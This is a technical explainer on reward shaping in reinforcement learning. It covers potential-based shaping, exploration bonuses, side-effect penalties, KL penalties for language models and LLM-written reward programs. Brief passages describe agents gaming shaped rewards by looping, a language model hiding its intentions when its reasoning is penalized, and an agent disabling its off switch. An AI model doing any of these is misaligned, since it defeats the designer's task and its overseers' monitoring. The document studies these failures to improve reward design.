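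Both methods assume that episodes end, since under PBIM an agent that circled forever would never reach the step where its earlier bonuses are subtracted. They also assume that a bonus does not depend on actions the agent takes after receiving it. Under these assumptions, PBIM's remaining shaping rewards always add up to minus the bonuses already received, adjusted for discounting, so the agent's next action cannot change their total. Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM in two small grid worlds, where it kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training. According to Bahrpeyma, the tests of GRM also used grid worlds with sparse rewards.

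In 2025, the group proposed Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), which adjusts the reward using the agent's own estimates of the task return and future bonuses, rather than requiring the bonuses to cancel out. If an action looks worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS lowers the reward just enough to keep the action worse overall. If the action looks at least as good for the task, ADOPS raises the reward if necessary so that the bonuses do not make the action worse overall.

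With a constant bonus of 0.3 for moving from A to B, an agent that walks straight to G would estimate that one extra lap is worth 0.81 in task reward and 0.27 in bonuses. The total of 1.08 is more than the 1 for stepping forward, so ADOPS would subtract slightly more than 0.08 from the reward for stepping back. With a bonus of 0.1, the total would be 0.90, and no correction would be needed.

ADOPS allows episodes that never end and bonuses that depend on later actions. Its guarantee assumes that training converges to stable policies and that the two conditions on good and bad actions hold at every step. The conditions depend on estimates that may be poor early in training, and the guarantee does not cover the agent's behaviour before it reaches its final policy.

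Bahrpeyma reports that the group tested these methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which an agent has to explore for a long time to find rare rewards. ADOPS kept the benefit of the novelty bonuses, while the earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploration without shaping. The earlier methods' guarantees do not rule out this outcome, because a correction can preserve the best policy and still remove the help the agent needs to find it.

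### Counting knowledge as part of the state

Bahrpeyma summarizes a broader approach to novelty bonuses by Lidayan and colleagues (2025), in which the state includes the agent's history of experience as a record of its knowledge. The value of a state then has two parts, the value of the information the agent could gain and the value of its physical situation given its current beliefs. A bonus is useful if it encourages behaviour that increases these values. A shaping reward can then be the discounted change in a potential that depends on the agent's history.

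One of their results concerns meta-reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for a learning algorithm that does well across many tasks. Shaping leaves the best algorithm unchanged if and only if it has this potential-based form. The other result gives a weaker guarantee for ordinary reinforcement learning. If the potential never falls during training and has an upper limit, the agent's policy eventually achieves a task return within any chosen distance of the best possible, though the result gives no fixed time by which this must happen in every task. For example, the potential might be the share of a building's rooms that the agent has ever entered. It can rise only until the agent has entered every room, so the incentive to find new rooms eventually ends.

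### Several agents

When several agents learn together, each one's best policy depends on what the others do. The guarantee therefore concerns Nash equilibria, which are combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko proved that potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, even if the potentials change during training. According to Grześ, Lu and colleagues had shown in 2011 that each agent can have its own fixed potential.

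Devlin and Kudenko tested their result on a game for two agents. The first agent's opening move leads either to a safe reward of 5 or to a second choice, where the agents receive 10 if they pick the same action and −10 if they don't. Agents that choose at random after the risky opening average 0, so the safe reward seems better early in learning. Without shaping, the agents learned to coordinate on the higher reward less than 10% of the time.

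Random potentials made the agents coordinate more often, even when the −10 outcome had a much higher potential than any other state. The agents never settled on that outcome, which is not an equilibrium because the first agent could do better by taking the safe option. Random shaping had slowed the maze agent, but here it improved the final result because it changed what the agents explored and therefore which equilibrium they reached.

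An outside party that supplies only potential-based shaping can therefore still influence how well a group does. In this game, the outcomes worth 5 and 10 are both equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents will learn.

The rule about episode endings applies here too. Grześ considered a version of the same game that ends after two moves. If the potential of the −10 state is large enough, ending there becomes the more rewarding outcome under R + F, which creates an equilibrium that the original game does not have. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode prevents this.

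If the agents share one reward, they also have to work out who contributed to it. A difference reward addresses this by measuring one agent's contribution to the group's performance. *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, by Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, combines difference rewards with potential-based shaping, through which a designer can also give the agents knowledge of the task.

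## How shaping changes the way a task is solved

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policies unchanged, but an agent may never reach one of them. The policy it has when training stops depends on its experience, which the shaping reward F influences from the first step. Designers also use shaping rewards that are meant to change the best policy, so that the agent does the task in a particular way.

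### Why learning can change when the best policy does not

The invariance theorem concerns the total shaping reward over a whole course of action, but a learner updates after single steps or short stretches. In the corridor with Φ(B) = 0.5, the agent gains 0.45 by stepping from A to B and loses it again one step later. Until the agent has learned about the later step, moving to B seems rewarding in itself.

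A tabular learner would correct this if it could try every action an unlimited number of times, but real training is finite. After fifty trips through the hundred-step corridor, the basic algorithm would still have learned nothing at the first state, while a potential can raise the estimate there on the first trip. Exploration adds to the effect, because an agent collects most of its data on the routes it currently rates highest. If it prefers one route early on, it learns little about the others.

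Neural networks can spread an early preference to states the agent has never visited, because an update for one state also changes the estimates for others. When several policies are equally good, F can determine which one the agent finds first, and the agent then has no reason to switch.

Several of the experiments below use Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which trains two networks, a policy and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from each state, and PPO makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic estimated. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* notes that if the critic's estimates were lower by exactly the potential Φ than they would be without shaping, the shaping reward F would cancel out whenever PPO compares an action's result with the critic's estimate. A potential therefore affects PPO's updates only to the extent that the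 critic has not learned to subtract it.

### Finding the gap in a wall or a line of lava

The same paper reports tests of this on two small navigation tasks. The agent starts in one corner of a grid and must reach the opposite corner. A line of wall or lava with a single gap crosses the grid. The program generates a new map for every episode. Stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. Reaching the goal earns a reward of up to 1, with less for slower routes. Episodes stop after 324 steps. The agent has no memory and sees only a patch of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 squares.

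The researchers compared two potentials. One was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other was minus the length of the shortest path around the obstacles. They scaled both to start at −1 and calculated them from the full map, which the agent never saw. They ran each version ten times for 3 million steps per run, with the same PPO settings. The table gives average success at the end of training, with the number of runs that never learned the task in brackets.

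| Task and view | No shaping | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 7 × 7 | 100% (0) | 97% (0) | 98% (0) |
| Wall, 5 × 5 | 96% (0) | 93% (0) | 68% (3) |
| Lava, 7 × 7 | 76% (1) | 61% (3) | 93% (0) |
| Lava, 5 × 5 | 71% (2) | 71% (1) | 89% (0) |

In the lava task, the shortest-path potential also made learning faster. With the larger view, average success over training was 84% with the shortest-path potential, 56% without shaping and 45% with the straight-line potential. The unshaped agents soon learned to avoid lava, and most of their later failures came from never finding the gap. The shortest-path potential leads agents through the gap, while the straight-line potential often leads them to a part of the lava without one. In the wall task with the larger view, unshaped agents already succeeded almost every time, so there was little to improve.

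Both potentials made the agents die more often early in training. In the first 500,000 steps with the larger view, 22.5% of unshaped episodes ended in lava, compared with 28.9% for the shortest-path potential and 53.3% for the straight-line one. This happens because a potential must be zero wherever an episode ends. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has not yet learned the value of the remaining steps has a reason to step into the lava. Subtracting a little from the potential next to the lava made no detectable difference.

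In the three failed runs of the wall task, the agents went in loops until time ran out. With a negative potential, even standing still earns a small positive reward. In these runs, an episode that timed out collected about 2.5 to 2.8 in total before discounting, while one that reached the goal collected about 2.1. This suggests the agents were looping to collect the small reward. To test this, the researchers added 1 to the shortest-path potential everywhere except in final states, which turned the reward for standing still into a penalty. Two of ten new runs still never learned, so the small reward cannot be the whole explanation.

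One possibility is that an agent with a small view cannot tell where it is on the map, so its critic cannot learn to subtract a potential that depends on position. Another is reward normalisation, a common step that rescales rewards during training and so changes the size of the shaping signal. The researchers tested neither explanation, and they used only one set of PPO settings. In the lava task, the result was borderline with the larger view (p = 0.0499 compared with no shaping) but clearer with the smaller one. The case for the shortest-path potential in this task is fairly good, but it is unknown whether it would hold in larger environments, where the shortest path is also harder to compute.

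### Adding a constant to the potential

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding the same number to every potential can determine whether an agent learns at all in the time available, even though it does not change how the potentials rank the states.

Suppose all of a Q-learner's estimates start at the same number, Q₀. The first time it takes an action that does not end the episode, it moves that action's estimate towards R + F + γQ₀. The estimate rises if

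R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if the left side is smaller. An agent that usually picks the highest estimate will repeat an action whose estimate has risen. To guide it well, good steps have to give more than (1 − γ)Q₀ and bad steps less.

If every estimate in the corridor with Φ(B) = 0.5 starts at −10, the dividing line is −1. Turning back at B gives a reward of −0.5, which is negative but above the line. If an agent starts at B and happens to turn back, a full-size update raises its estimate for turning back from −10 to −9.5. The estimate for stepping forward is still −10, so the agent will keep turning back until it steps forward by chance.

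If the designer adds 10 to the potentials of A and B and leaves G at zero, turning back gives a shaping reward of 0.9 × 10 − 10.5 = −1.5, and the estimate for turning back falls to −10.5. The next time the agent is at B, it steps forward. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the designer could get the same result by leaving the potential alone and starting the estimates 10 higher. Changing the potential is easier with a neural network, because its starting estimates come from random initial parameters.

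Müller and Kudenko's general rule is to add b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state that does not end the episode. This adds b to the reward for every step except the last. They set b to (1 − γ)Q₀ minus the usual task reward per step, which gives the 10 used above.

Even with the ideal potential, V\*, the effect of shaping depends on the agent's starting estimates. On a 25 × 25 grid, agents shaped with V\* learned quickly when their estimates started at 0, but had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1. Müller and Kudenko then tried deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network. In the Mountain Car task, a car must rock back and forth in a valley to build up enough speed to climb out, and each step gives a reward of −1. The potential was the car's speed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent solved the task reliably only with b =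 0 and b = 1, and did best with b = 1, which cancels the −1 at each step. With γ = 0.99, setting b = 1 is equivalent to subtracting 100 from the potential. In a pole-balancing task that gives a reward of 1 per step, agents with zero or negative values of b did better than those without shaping, while agents with positive values scored close to zero.

Adding a large constant to the potential makes every ending either highly rewarded or heavily penalized, because the final potential must stay at zero. In a grid where each step gave a reward of −1, the recommended constant made endings so rewarding that in some runs the agent kept returning to a square where the time limit had stopped an earlier episode. A large positive potential also makes the shaping reward negative for small improvements. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving from a potential of 10 to one of 10.5 gives 0.9 × 10.5 − 10 =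 −0.55.

The scale of the potential matters as well as its level. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues point out that designers have to find both a good heuristic and a good scale by testing, which uses up some of the experience that shaping was supposed to save.

### A running humanoid

Most early evidence that potentials speed up learning came from grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) tested them on a simulated humanoid robot that had to run and turn as commanded. The policy controlled ten leg joints. The basic reward covered speed, turning and smooth, efficient movement. The researchers added three shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 m and a symmetrical leg posture. In one version the robot received these terms directly at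 every step, while in another they served as potentials, so the robot received only the changes in them.

All three versions reached similar performance over ten runs each. Potential-based shaping made learning only slightly faster but more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct shaping and 2.03 for the basic reward. It also needed less tuning. When the researchers varied each weight from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times that value, the direct shaping terms often outweighed the basic reward, and the robot neglected it. The results with potential-based shaping changed far less.

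Without shaping, the robot learned to run with its legs turned inward, probably because this kept it from falling early in training. The habit persisted and made the robot unstable in fast turns. Both kinds of shaping removed the habit. Robots trained with potential-based shaping also scored slightly better on the basic reward, which suggests that the unshaped robots had settled on a suboptimal policy. However, the researchers had set γ to 1 in the shaping term because the standard formula made training unstable. This removes the small reward or penalty for standing still, but strict policy invariance no longer holds.

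The two versions also led to different running heights. The robot that received the height reward directly ran at 0.596 m, almost exactly the requested 0.60 m, while the one with potentials ran at 0.639 m. That extra freedom is welcome if the designer only wanted help with learning to run, but it makes the potential unsuitable if the robot was meant to run at 0.60 m.

### Why feedback that comes sooner saves time

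Laud and DeJong explained the benefit of shaping with the "reward horizon", their term for roughly the number of decisions an agent must look ahead to tell which action is best. More exactly, an MDP has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold in every state the best policy visits. Comparing courses of action over the next H steps must identify the right first action, and the best course must outperform the others by enough, relative to chance variation, that a reasonable number of trials will reveal the difference.

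The hundred-step corridor has a reward horizon of about a hundred, because the rewards for the first steps are the same whether the agent walks towards the goal or turns back. With Φ = V\*, the horizon is 1, because the reward for a single step shows which action is better. With two actions and no randomness, the agent has 2 action sequences to compare over a horizon of 1 and 32,768 over a horizon of 15.

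Laud and DeJong proved that a simple algorithm can exploit a short horizon, H. Its learning time grows exponentially with H, but for a fixed H it depends on the number of states the best policy is likely to visit, not the total number of states. They then tested ordinary Q-learning on a simulated walking machine that took about 30 actions per episode, using the same shaping function throughout but varying how often the learner received the shaping reward. The machine first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes when the reward came after every action, 2,700 when it came every 5 actions, 4,500 when it came every 15, and 7,000 without shaping. They had picked the best shaping function from their earlier work, so the experiment shows the value of prompt feedback when the feedback is accurate.

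Littman and co-authors (2022) recommend two aims for reward design, a shorter horizon and a large action gap (the difference in value between the best action and the alternatives). Potential-based shaping can help only with the horizon, since it leaves the action gap unchanged.

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied how much of the environment an agent can avoid exploring. Without prior knowledge, even the best general exploration strategy may have to visit every state at least once. They gave their algorithm a rough estimate of V\* and a multiplier that kept the product at or above the true value. The algorithm used this product as a ceiling on its own estimates.

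Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a long corridor and the goal is at the right-hand end. If going right is worth 0.35 and the ceiling for going left is 0.2, the agent stops going left after only a few tries. It never has to explore the states it can reach only by going left, however many there are. Gupta and colleagues proved that the main part of the learning effort then depends on the number of states that remain. Their algorithm also scaled its bonuses for trying rarely used actions by the estimate, so it explored unpromising states less.

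In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, the benefit was large in a corridor with a useless half and much smaller in one where every path led towards the goal. Capping values usually helped more than scaling bonuses. Very inaccurate estimates slowed learning, especially when there were few routes to the goal. Gupta and colleagues used the estimate to cap values and scale bonuses but never added it to the reward, so their proof does not directly cover the usual kind of shaping. The proof still gives a reason to expect shaping to help most where the designer can rule out whole regions.

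For language models that act over many steps, potentials can distinguish good moves from bad ones within failed attempts. Since every failed attempt scores zero, training on the final score alone gives a useful step the same credit as a pointless one. In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt the same task several times and set each state's potential to the average return of the attempts that passed through it. Suppose a household task requires opening a cabinet, and a quarter of the attempts that reached the closed cabinet succeeded, compared with half of those that reached the open one. Ignoring discounting and a rescaling step, opening the cabinet gets credit for the difference, 0.25, even in an attempt that later failed. The method gives this signal less weight as the model succeeds more often. It performed well on sets of household and shopping tasks. Zheng and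 colleagues do not claim policy invariance, since they use the potentials to score actions and do not add them to the reward.

### Rewards for a manner of moving

If a designer cares how the agent does the task, potential-based shaping can't build that preference into the final policy, because its rewards add up to the same total for every policy. A reward that favors one way of acting has to give some policies a higher total than others, so the designer needs to know what that reward can override.

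In computer animation, for example, a reward for forward progress can make a simulated character cross an obstacle course, but the character may flail its arms or drag a leg. Writing a formula for natural movement is very hard, so *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) lets designers supply examples instead, such as recordings of actors running, jumping and rolling. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the recorded movements from the character's. The character earns a style reward for movements that the discriminator classifies as recorded, and trains on a weighted sum of this and the task reward.

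The character does not have to copy any particular clip. On the obstacle course, it learned when to run, jump or roll without anyone labelling the clips or choosing between them. With a different set of clips and the same task reward, the character performs the same task in a different style. The discriminator keeps learning alongside the character, so the style reward for a given movement changes during training.

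Roboticists have adopted the method. *PhysHSI* (2025), a system for humanoid robots that handle objects, uses

reward = w_G × task reward + w_R × regularisation reward + w_S × style reward

where the regularisation reward discourages excessive force and speed in the joints. In *Manipulate as Human* (2025), which trains robots to use tools, the researchers set the balance between style and task by hand before training.

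If two routes have the same task return, any positive weight on style makes the agent prefer the more natural one. If the more natural route is slower, the weight determines how much task return the agent will give up to take it. A style reward can also discourage finishing. Suppose the corridor agent earns w for each graceful step. Walking straight to G returns 0.9 + 1.9w and circling gracefully forever returns 10w, so circling is better once w exceeds about 0.11. This problem matters less for a task such as running, which has no finishing point.

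Style and task can also conflict when the examples do not suit the situation. The usual method compares the robot with the whole collection of example clips, whatever the robot is doing. If the collection contains many clips of slow walking and few of running, a robot told to run may lose style reward for running. *Learning Context-Aware Motion Priors for Humanoid Control* (2026) adds a component that learns which movements suit which task situations. This improved task performance and learning speed on five humanoid tasks, with two kinds of style reward. A better-matched style reward can apparently recover some of the task performance lost with a poorly matched one.

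### Penalties for side effects

A task reward usually covers only a few of the things people care about. A robot rewarded for crossing a room has no reason to avoid a vase on the way, and a designer cannot list everything it might break. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a penalty that does not require such a list. The agent learns how well it could achieve several auxiliary goals, and the penalty measures how much each action changes this compared with doing nothing:

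F(s, a) = −λ × average of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

Here Qᵢ is the action value for auxiliary goal i, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The published method also rescales the penalty, but this does not change the idea.

Suppose a robot can reach an exit by pushing a box into a corner, where the box will be stuck for good, or by taking a longer way around. Pushing the box gives a task return of 0.9, and going around gives 0.81. One auxiliary goal is to have the box in its original place. The value of this goal is 0.9 if the robot does nothing, 0 if it pushes the box, and 0.81 if it starts to walk around. The penalties are then 0.9λ for pushing and 0.09λ for going around. Counting only this one decision, the robot goes around when λ is between about 0.11 and 9. It pushes the box when λ is lower and does nothing when λ is higher.

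Most penalties will have a narrower range than this one, but the example shows why the penalty is larger for irreversible actions than for detours. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also penalises the agent for gaining abilities, for instance by disabling its own off switch. Turner and colleagues found that randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough to produce cautious and effective behaviour in small grid worlds. The designer therefore doesn't need to know which side effects matter, but the penalty is the same for harmless and harmful changes that affect the auxiliary goals equally.

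### Keeping a language model close to a reference model

Designers could also penalize signs of cheating in a language model's written reasoning, but this can teach the model to hide its intentions instead of giving them up. OpenAI (2026) says in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that its graders do not see that reasoning.

A more common constraint applies to the probabilities of the model's answers. Before reinforcement learning begins, the trainer keeps a copy of the model, called the reference model. For an answer y, the shaping reward is

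F(y) = −β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives this answer, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model loses reward for answers that have become more likely than they were in the reference model. The average of the logarithm over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Zheng and colleagues include a KL penalty in their training objective, as do many other methods.

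If the model could adopt any probabilities at all, the best choice would be

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this formula into the quantity that training maximizes, which is the average of R minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. It becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence between π and π\*. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is smallest, at zero, when π equals π\*.

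Suppose a question has two correct answers, which earn a task reward of 1, and one wrong answer, which earns 0. With β = 0.5, the formula multiplies the reference probability of each correct answer by exp(2), or about 7.39, and leaves the wrong answer's probability unchanged. Dividing each result by their total, 4.19, gives the new probabilities.

| Answer | Reference probability | After multiplying | New probability |
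|---|---|---|---|
| First correct answer | 0.4 | 2.96 | 0.70 |
| Second correct answer | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Under R alone, a model scores the same whether it always gives the first correct answer, always gives the second, or mixes the two. The penalty selects one mixture, in which the first answer stays four times as likely as the second, and this preserves the reference model's way of answering. The task reward makes correct answers more common, and the reference model determines how often each one appears relative to the others.

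However, the model still gives the wrong answer 12% of the time. The best policy under R alone would never do so, so the penalty has changed which policy is best. A smaller β reduces the error rate, which in this example is 27% with β = 1 and 0.7% with β = 0.2. As β approaches zero, the probabilities approach 0.8, 0.2 and 0.

The penalty also limits how much a model can improve on questions it usually gets wrong. With β = 0.5, the odds of a correct answer can rise by a factor of at most 7.39. If the reference model is right 1% of the time, the trained model can be right at most about 7% of the time. Designers who want a model to learn something new therefore need a small β or a reference model updated during training.

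The same formula shows what happens when a verifier accepts wrong answers. If the verifier also gave the wrong answer in the table a reward of 1, all three probabilities would be multiplied by 7.39 and, after division by the new total, return to 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. In general, the penalty would keep the share of accepted answers that are wrong the same as in the reference model. This holds only for the exact solution. A real model learns from a sample of answers through a network that generalizes between them, so that share can still grow during training.

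## Revising the shaping reward during training

During training, an agent's mistakes can show what is wrong with F, and the designer can then change it. The general loop has four steps:

1. Train the agent on R + F for a number of episodes.
2. Observe what it does and measure its return under R alone.
3. Update F by some rule.
4. Go back to the first step.

The rule for revising the shaping reward may be a schedule, a person's judgement, an optimisation algorithm or a language model's rewrite. We assume for now that whoever applies it wants the agent to do well on the task reward R, because revision by parties with other aims raises separate problems.

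Kwon, ElSayed-Aly and Feng (2024), in *Adaptive Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning*, give an example of a reward whose best policy leaves the task unfinished. A robot has 25 steps to collect an orange flag and a blue flag, in either order, without touching a yellow one. It earns 1 for each flag it collects, with γ = 0.9. If it goes to the blue flag first, it gets there in 10 steps, for a return of 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, but runs out of time before reaching the orange one. If it goes to the orange flag first, it needs 16 steps to get there and 4 more to reach the blue one, for a return of only 0.9¹⁵ + 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.34.

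Kwon and colleagues' program checks the success rate after a set number of episodes. If the rate is too low, it adds a constant, such as 100, to the estimated distance from success of the furthest stage the robot reached and of every less advanced stage. The robot's reward is the fall in this distance, so reaching the second flag now gives a reward of 101 instead of 1, and finishing the task gives a return of about 13.9. They report that such revisions generally did better than their baselines, some of which used potential-based shaping.

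### Fading the shaping reward out

The simplest rule is to multiply F by a weight that falls to zero on a fixed schedule, regardless of the agent's behaviour, much as PIES does with its advice. The agent learns from R alone by the end, so a designer can use an F that would be harmful if it stayed, such as a large bonus for moving from A to B in the corridor.

If F fades too late, the agent may not have time to unlearn the behavior it learned from F. Suppose a Q-learner has learned to circle because of a bonus of 0.3, and the trainer removes the bonus all at once. The learner's estimate for turning back at B is 1.42, compared with 1 for stepping forward. With full-size updates, each lap multiplies the estimate for turning back by 0.81, so it falls to 1.15 and then to 0.93, and the agent changes course after two laps. With γ = 0.99, the estimate starts at 14.9 and the agent needs 135 laps.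 Smaller updates take even longer. Unlearning is also harder if the policy has become nearly certain to turn back, because the agent then rarely tries the better action.

If F fades too early, the agent may not yet have learned enough from R to manage without F. Suppose a small bonus for each forward step leads an agent through the hundred-step corridor. Each trip carries the value of the goal back by only one state. If the trainer removes the bonus after ten trips, only the estimates for the last ten states reflect R. The estimates for earlier states come entirely from F, and they shrink towards zero as the agent revisits those states without the bonus.

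The right time to fade F therefore depends on the learner's progress, which a fixed schedule doesn't measure. A program can instead adjust F's weight according to results. Zheng and colleagues, for example, reduced the influence of their potentials as the model succeeded more often.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Edit Next*, use a rule that can also raise a weight again. They trained a model for Alibaba's Qwen app that suggests further edits to a user's image. One of its rewards is for short suggestions and another is for variety among them. After each batch of training, the program raises the weight on either reward if the model missed the target for that reward, and lowers it if the model met the target. They capped these weights because too much pressure for variety can make the model invent objects that are not in the image.

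A trainer does not need to fade out a potential-based F to protect the best policy. A trainer who fades it out for another reason, such as reducing noise, should treat the weight as part of the changing potential.

### Human trainers

A person watching the agent can decide what to reward during training. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a method in which a person signals approval or disapproval as the agent acts. The agent learns a model, H(s, a), of how the person would respond to each action, and chooses the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up predicted approval over future steps, because Knox and Stone assume the person has already considered where the action leads.

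TAMER has no task reward. Knox and Stone added one in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (2010), calling the combination TAMER+RL. They compared eight ways of combining H with R on the Mountain Car task, and four were successful:

| Method | How the agent uses H |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Trains on R + wH |
| Q augmentation | Adds wH to its Q estimates, both when learning and when choosing actions |
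| Action biasing | Adds wH to its Q estimates only when choosing actions |
| Control sharing | Sometimes takes the action with the highest H instead of its own choice |

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012) tested these four methods on a second task, balancing a pole on a cart. Action biasing and control sharing, which change only the agent's choice of action, tended to work best. The paper also let the trainer give feedback at any time during learning, and this feedback had more influence in situations similar to those the trainer had recently commented on.

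The corridor example suggests why it can help to keep a person's signals out of the reward. Suppose the trainer correctly gives a signal of 0.3 for every forward step and nothing for stepping back. If the agent adds these signals to its reward, stepping from B to G is worth 1.3, but turning back and circling forever is worth 0.9 × 0.3/0.19 = 1.42. The agent therefore circles, even though the trainer never approved of turning back. With action biasing, the agent compares 1 + 0.3 for stepping forward with 0.81 for stepping back, and goes to G.

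People also use rewards in ways that standard learning algorithms are not designed to handle. In *Teachable Robots*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2008) asked people without special training to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by sending it rewards. People rewarded what the robot had just done, but also used rewards to encourage what they wanted it to do next. A standard learner credits both kinds of reward to past actions. If a trainer rewards the corridor agent at B to encourage it to step forward, the agent credits the reward to its last move, from A to B. The trainer has unintentionally given the bonus that can make circling the best policy.

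The people in this study also gave more positive than negative feedback, and changed how they taught as they came to understand the robot. The robot learned better when Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to guide its next action. Having people give evaluation and guidance separately is more reliable than using an algorithm to infer which one they meant.

### The best reward for a limited agent

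A program can also search for a good training reward. Singh, Lewis, Barto and Sorg (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, call this the optimal reward problem. Instead of assuming that an agent should train on its designer's reward, they ask which training reward r produces the best results under R:

r\* = the r that maximises the average return under R of an agent that learns from r

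The search covers the agent's whole lifetime, including its mistakes while learning. It does not have to keep R as a separate term, although any r can be written as R + F by setting F = r − R.

In one experiment, an agent moved around a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The designer's reward counted only the time the agent was not hungry, but the agent could eat only when it was not thirsty. Agents scored higher on the designer's reward when their training reward also depended on thirst. The extra reward helped them learn to drink, which the designer's reward encouraged only indirectly.

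An agent with unlimited knowledge and computing power would gain nothing from a different reward, because it would already get the highest possible return under R. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) therefore attribute the benefit to the agent's limits. For example, an agent that looks only one step ahead cannot tell from R alone which way to go at the start of the hundred-step corridor. Adding a reward of 0.3 for every forward step leads it to the goal. An agent that plans far ahead would do well with R alone, but with the added reward it turns back just before the goal and moves back and forth forever, because doing so is worth 1.42 and finishing is worth 1.3.

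Improving the agent can turn a helpful F into a harmful one. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and co-authors (2023) found that rewards tuned by trial and error can also be overfitted to a particular learning algorithm and its settings. A revised F therefore needs retesting whenever the learner changes substantially.

Some methods keep adjusting the reward to the learner. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a teacher who already knows the best policy and chooses rewards that will be informative for the learner's current policy. Such a teacher is useful for studying reward design but unavailable for a task that nobody has solved. In another method in the thesis, the agent learns its own shaping reward during training, without a teacher.

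### Learning how far to trust a given reward

Hu, Wang and co-authors (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, start with an F that someone has already written, which may be good in some situations and bad in others. They learn a weight z for each state and action:

training reward = R + z(s, a)F(s, a)

The method has two levels. At the lower level, the agent improves its policy using this training reward. At the upper level, a program estimates how a small change in z would alter the policy the agent learns, and how that change in policy would affect the agent's return under R. The program then moves z in the direction that raises this return, and the agent continues learning with the new weights.

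Suppose the corridor agent steps forward at B half the time, and the shaping reward F, which has a single weight z, is 1 for each move from A to B. If the chance of stepping forward rises by one percentage point, the return under R from B rises by about 0.0054, while the weighted shaping return falls by about 0.0254z. With z = 0.3, the loss is larger than the gain, so the agent learns to turn back more often. The upper level evaluates the result using R alone, so it lowers z. Once z falls below 0.211, the agent starts learning to step forward.

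Lowering z below zero helps further, because the bonus becomes a penalty for extra laps and the agent learns to step forward faster than it would from R alone. In experiments on pole balancing and simulated robots, Hu, Wang and co-authors found that their algorithms could make full use of helpful shaping rewards and ignore unhelpful ones or even turn them into helpful ones.

However, the upper level needs information from R to adjust z. If an agent has never reached the end of the hundred-step corridor, its measured return under R is zero whatever the value of z, so the upper level has no evidence for changing z. The method is better suited to correcting a doubtful shaping reward than to finding a first success in a task with very sparse rewards.

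### Language models that write the reward

A language model can write the shaping reward F as a short program from a task description, then revise it after seeing the results. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied this process mainly on small grid worlds. In one, DoorKey-8×8, an agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the shaping reward in Python, and the agent trained on it using PPO.

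Two faults were common in the reward programs. In "reward flooding", small rewards for ordinary steps add up to more than the reward for finishing. One program gave 0.02 for every forward step in DoorKey-8×8, and the agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. Other programs contained errors about the environment, such as mixing up the numbers that stood for different actions. Less often, the rewards were too small to help.

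To repair these faults, the researchers trained an agent on each new reward for 500 episodes and applied diagnostic rules. If the average training reward was above 0.5 but the success rate was below 20%, the program sent the language model a warning about possible reward hacking. If both were below 0.1, the warning was that the shaping might be too weak. The model then rewrote F, up to three times, before a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes. The table gives average success over ten runs.

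| Task | No shaping | Written once | Revised | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

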